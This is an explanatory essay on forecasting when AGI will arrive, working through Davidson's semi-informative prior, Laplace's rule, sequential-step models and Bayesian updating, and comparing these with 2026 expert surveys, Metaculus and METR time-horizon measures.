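Davidson grants that a constant chance of success is unrealistic and that AGI will come in stages that build on earlier progress. His simplest remedy is to count failures from a later date. If research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years, the forecaster can start in 1966. With 60 failures instead of 70, Laplace's rule gives a 14.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 instead of 12.3%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 2.7% instead of 2.6%. Davidson isn't fully satisfied with this remedy, because the chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in 1966.

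He also argues that the shape of the distribution matters less than the judgements behind it. With any reasonable method, a forecaster must judge how hard AGI looked at the start, how much the failures should lower the estimate, and how quickly research effort will grow. He expects that if she keeps those judgements and changes only the mathematical form, her chance of AGI by 2036 will change by less than a factor of two. It would change more only if the method treated the years from 2020 to 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely to produce AGI, which he thinks nobody could justify under deep uncertainty.

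Part of his evidence is a comparison with distributions that fall more slowly over time. Under his rule, the probability that AGI first arrives in a given year, as judged in 1956, is highest for 1957 and falls each year after. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the rule gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He compares this with 16% for a flat distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over 100 years. But the 16% is the chance as judged in 1956. After 64 years without AGI, only 36 of the 100 years remain, so the chance that it arrives in the next 16 is 16/36, or 44%, five times the figure from his rule.

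For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same correction raises the figure from the flat distribution from 5.3% to 6.8%, compared with 4.2% under Davidson's rule. His central estimate is therefore still within a factor of two of the flat figure, but the general claim needs a condition. A flat distribution that gives each year a probability of 1/100 implies that AGI must arrive by 2056, and Davidson says his method is unsuitable for anyone who knows of such a deadline. The claim is more plausible for forecasters who know of no deadline. Davidson examined only a few alternatives, and he describes the argument as inconclusive.

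### Steps in sequence

To test the assumption of a constant chance more directly, Davidson simulated models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Each step has its own unknown chance of success, and researchers can complete at most one per trial. In these models, the chance of AGI in the next year starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. He chose the inputs so that the chance of AGI within the first century was the same as under his rule. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtook the rule's after about 50 years, and from then on the two stayed within a factor of about two of each other.

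A model with two steps is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each step has a median wait of B years, the wait for the later step begins when the earlier one is complete, and the difficulty of one step is no evidence about the other. The chance that a single step takes more than T years is B/(B + T). For two steps, we add the chance that the earlier step alone takes more than T years to the chance that it finishes in time but the later one doesn't. Treating time as continuous, the total is:

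chance that two steps take more than T years = 2B/(2B + T) + [2B²/(2B + T)²] × ln(1 + T/B)

With B = 75, this gives about a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, the same as a single step with a median wait of 300 years. The forecasts for ten years ahead compare as follows:

| Years so far without AGI | One step, median wait 300 years | Two steps, median wait 75 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.7% |
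| 30 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 70 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 2.3% |

At the start, the two-step forecast is less than a quarter of the other forecast, which fits the common-sense view that AGI was less likely in the first years of research than later. The forecasts are equal after 30 years, and after 70 the two-step forecast is about a third higher. So for a forecaster in 2026 who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, assuming a constant chance makes little difference.

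The agreement depends on holding the chance for the first century fixed. A forecaster who decides that needing many steps makes AGI much less likely in that century would give a lower forecast. Davidson notes that a very low first estimate combined with a hundred separate requirements could make the chance of AGI by 2036 negligible. He gives that view some weight but thinks confidence in it would be unreasonable. He is also unwilling to accept a sequential model that keeps the chance very low for more than 60 years merely because AGI needs several steps.

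### When the forecaster can see a step

The forecasts agree because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. In the two-step model, after 70 years without AGI, there is a 62% chance that neither step is complete and a 38% chance that one is. The 3.4% forecast is an average over these two situations, in which the chances of AGI are very different.

If she learns that neither step is complete, her chance of AGI within ten years falls to 0.4%, because researchers would have to finish both in that time. If she learns only that the earlier step is complete, her chance rises to 8.3%. If she learns that researchers completed it this year, and so have only just begun the later step, her chance is 11.8%. The constant-chance rule gives 2.6% in all three cases, since AGI hasn't arrived in any of them. That is more than six times the right figure in the first case and less than a third of it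 in the other two.

Davidson's model of independent parts depends just as heavily on how many parts are known to be missing. His defence of the constant chance applies only to a forecaster without such knowledge. He says that such a prior isn't useful when better information is available, and that nobody should use one to predict the next iPhone's release date after Apple has announced it.

A forecaster of AGI has no announced date and no agreed list of steps, so she can't count the steps that remain. She may also doubt that the steps are independent, since a method that solved one problem quickly might help with the next. But even uncertain information can change her forecast. If progress in AI makes her 80% confident that the earlier of the two steps is complete, her probability of AGI within ten years is 6.7%, about twice what it was when she knew only that AGI had not arrived.

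## What the evidence up to 2026 does to the estimate

Laplace's rule counts only the years without AGI, so it gives AGI the same 1/72 chance of arriving in 2027 whether AI research stalled in 1990 or is a month from success. A lower first-trial probability changes the number, but the estimate still doesn't depend on research progress.

Davidson's method excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, which he lists among its weaknesses. He concedes that "for some, this is the most important evidence we have." In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of the time couldn't run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research, and he didn't expect that to change within a few years. His imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, doesn't know this and so can't use it to rule out AGI before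 2023.

The same evidence can make AGI less likely soon and more likely later. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gave a 4.4% chance of AGI in 2021 to 2023 and a 15.3% chance in 2024 to 2036. Suppose that, compared with a world where AGI comes after 2036 or never, AI was a tenth as likely to look as it did in 2020 if AGI was coming by 2023, and twice as likely if it was coming between 2024 and 2036. With these invented factors, the chance of AGI by 2023 falls to 0.4%, while the chance by 2036 rises from 19.8% to 28%.

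### Current forecasts

At the end of 2026, the plain rule gives a 12.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and the version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 2.6%. Most recent forecasts are higher, but they define the event in different ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). In the survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.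 The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement this century, so the experts give AGI less than even odds by then. Multiplying their median answers, which is only approximate, gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with the chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 1,580 researchers, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

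*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives a median forecast for the arrival of AGI of about 2033 on the forecasting website Metaculus in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition of AGI as too strict in one way and too loose in another. It requires robotics, which could delay the date, but an AI system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

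The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

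The table compares these forecasts with what the two rules give for the same dates.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Plain rule | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's criteria | 50% by about 2033 | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | 15.5% | 3.4% |
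| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | 18.4% | 4.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | 50.3% | 16.3% |

The plain rule agrees almost exactly with the last forecast, but this is a coincidence and gives the rule little support. The same researchers put a closely related event 56 years earlier, even though the rule assigns both events the same probabilities.

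Researchers' forecasts have also moved in the opposite direction from the rule's. In AI Impacts' surveys, the even-odds date for machines that surpass people at every task went from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. Over the same eight years, the median date under Laplace's rule went from 2077 to 2093. Each year without AGI makes that date two years later, one because the year has passed and another because the longer record implies a longer wait. A forecaster who uses only the rule can never move her date earlier, so the researchers must have been responding to something else.

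That may not have been good evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks them, although the data are limited. The 2024 answer of 18 years fits that pattern, but habit alone can't explain the change from the 2016 answer of 45 years.

### Measures of progress

METR, a group that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. It is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

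The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon at 50% success has doubled about every seven months. If the 80% horizon grows at that rate, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

This is good evidence that AI systems can complete longer programming tasks than before, but nobody knows what time horizon AGI would need. A model that can complete eight-hour programming tasks might still fail as a manager or a teacher. Scores can also rise faster than usefulness, because developers can train models to do well on a test and test questions can leak into the training data.

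A second measure is meant to cover all of human cognition. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted psychological tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues quote scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. OpenAI released the two models about two and a half years apart, so a straight line through the scores reaches 100% in early 2029.

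That calculation would be better than any version of Laplace's rule if progress towards AGI were as steady as the growth in transistors per chip, but two scores can't show that it is. Long-term memory was one of GPT-5's serious weaknesses, and researchers could solve it quickly or remain stuck for years. A score of 100% also wouldn't show that a system could do every job as cheaply as a human.

The third measure is the speed of research. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR wouldn't be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

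A forecaster can put this into the rule by counting each coming year as two trials. The ten years to 2036 contain 20 trials, which raises the plain rule's forecast from 12.3% to 22% and the other from 2.6% to 5.1%. This assumes that the whole field speeds up as much as one company and stays at that speed. The calculation still ignores how much work remains, which matters more. Doubling the speed brings AGI within ten years if the remaining work would have taken 15 years at the old pace, but not if it would have taken 100.

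### Updating the odds

A forecaster can combine such evidence with a prior using Bayes' rule. She takes the prior odds of AGI by 2036 and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't.

The plain rule's 12.3% corresponds to odds of 10 to 71. Suppose that the AI systems of 2026 are five times as likely to exist if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds then become 50 to 71, or a 41% chance. Under the rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the odds start at 10 to 369, and multiplying them by five raises the chance from 2.6% to 12%. The ratio of five is invented, and the table shows how much the estimate changes with it.

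| Likelihood ratio | AGI by 2036, starting from the plain rule | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 12% |
| 20 | 74% | 35% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% |

Evidence with a ratio of 5 only brings the second forecaster to about where the first one started. The odds in the two columns differ by a factor of 5.2, however strong the evidence is. So the choice of prior still matters in 2026, unless the evidence is strong enough to push both forecasts close to certainty.

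To justify a ratio of 5, a forecaster has to estimate how likely AI systems as capable as today's were to exist by 2026, both if AGI arrives by 2036 and if it doesn't. She might say 50% and 10%. But there is only one history of AI, so she can't get these percentages by counting how often each case occurs. She could get them from a detailed model of AI progress, but such a model would probably also give her a date for AGI, so she would hardly need the prior.

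People who have predicted recent progress well might be best placed to supply a ratio. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

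Faster progress than expected gives most forecasters a reason to bring their dates forward, but it doesn't determine by how much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what high scores imply for real work. A good record of predicting test scores therefore doesn't show that a person's likelihood ratio for AGI is right.

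### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who can't estimate a ratio might use a published forecast as her evidence instead, but the people who made it had already combined a prior with what they knew about AI. Suppose an expert starts from the plain rule, applies a ratio of 5 because of METR's results, and announces 41%. A reader who adopts the 41% and applies the same ratio for the same results counts them twice and gets 78%. Lowering the expert's forecast because of the seventy years without AGI would be a mistake in the opposite direction, since the expert has already taken those years into account.

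A reader would have to divide an expert's current odds by the expert's prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio. Surveys seldom collect prior odds, and many respondents have probably never chosen a prior explicitly.

Separate measures of progress can overlap too. Longer time horizons, higher test scores and faster research at Anthropic partly reflect the same improvements in the same models. If a forecaster gives each of the three a likelihood ratio of 5 and multiplies them as if they were independent, the plain rule's 12.3% becomes 95%.

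Davidson suggests moving the prior towards the experts' forecasts according to how much one trusts them. An equally weighted average of the expert panel's 20% by 2039 and the 3.4% from a first-trial probability of 1/300 is about 12%. Averaging avoids multiplying the same evidence, but choosing the weights requires judgement. If the experts have already considered how slowly ambitious projects usually succeed, averaging also counts that consideration twice.

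### How forecasters have treated the prior since 2023

Davidson's 2023 model uses the kind of evidence that his 2021 study left out. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, the model follows a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Its inputs include how easily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how quickly training becomes more efficient. Under many assumptions, the transition from AI that helps slightly with research to AI that can replace the researchers takes only a few years. The model depends on claims about how AGI will come about, which the prior was meant to avoid.

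Some people thought the prior should have lost its influence by then. One critic complained that funders gave the 2021 study far too much weight, even though its method had failed to predict AI that could pass the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation). The critic regarded that test as an engineering goal much like AGI.

The claim that the method failed is too strong. With a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the method gives an 18% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test by the end of 2023. Events with an 18% chance happen often enough that one of them can't refute a forecast. Laplace's plain rule would have given 99%, but that doesn't prove the plain rule is right.

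The complaint is more persuasive as a point about missing evidence. Progress in conversation is evidence about how near AGI is, but the prior can't incorporate it.

By 2026 the prior had a minor place in the literature. Sarma and colleagues discuss it in an appendix to their review, as an outside check on models built from technical trends. They report central estimates ranging from the 2030s to mid-century. This doesn't match the 2021 study, whose high estimate gives less than a 50% chance this century. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked and revised it.

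Other writers also want forecasters to keep a wide range of dates, but their reason is disagreement among informed people. They argue that this disagreement is too great for anyone to be confident in an early or a late date, and that plans should allow for both. Laplace's rule also produces a wide range, but that range would be just as wide if all the experts agreed.

The best reason to keep an outside estimate is that other methods can all be wrong in the same way. Many of them extend the same trends in computing power and test scores, so a slowdown would make them wrong together. A prior based on how long other technologies took doesn't depend on those trends. It may also steady a forecaster when opinion moves quickly. *AI 2027* had moved its estimates later, towards 2030, before returning to 2027 in November 2026.

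An outside estimate also shows how strong the evidence has to be to support a given forecast. To reach a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster who starts from the plain rule needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, and one who starts from a first-trial probability of 1/300 needs a ratio of about 37. If the second forecaster doubts that the evidence is that strong, she has to lower her forecast or explain why 1/300 was too low.

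The case for dropping the estimate starts from Davidson's own view that the prior isn't useful when better evidence is available. By 2026 there was far more such evidence than in 2021. The two priors also differ by a factor of five, so someone unsure which to use has a wide range of answers before seeing any evidence. If she also has to guess the likelihood ratio, the calculation can make her final figure look more exact than it is.

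However, people who skip the calculation still have to guess. Someone who goes straight to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 has judged how much recent progress should outweigh seventy years without it, but other people can't see how they made that judgement. The outside estimate is more useful for exposing that judgement than as a forecast to average with the others.

### Whether the latest trial has failed

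The count of seventy failures assumes that everyone can tell whether AGI exists, which was easy until recently. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, and 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

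That definition is easier to meet than the definition of AGI used for the rule, which covers virtually every cognitive task and limits cost. One could reasonably say that AI has met the first definition but not the second. The sample is also small, and 52.4% of the researchers thought that reaching AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough.

The dispute hardly changes the estimated rate. Counting only the 67 failures up to 2023 gives a 1/69 chance for the next trial instead of 1/72. But if a trial has already succeeded, there is nothing left to forecast. A forecaster therefore has to choose a definition before counting, and can't change it later just because a system has come close to meeting it.

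Some forecasts don't define AGI. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the following twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions each year, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that one. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This question has a clear answer, but it measures the panel's opinion, which could change some time after the technology does.

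The limit on cost can also determine whether a system counts as AGI. A system that does every job well for three times a human's pay would be cheap enough under the panel's definition but not under Davidson's. A forecaster using the panel's definition would then record a success that year, while one using Davidson's would record another failure, although they agree about everything the system can do.

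Outsiders might also learn of a success late. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI system first has a capability, probably inside the company that built it, and when people use it widely. If a company built AGI and kept it private for a year, everyone else would count that year as another failure.
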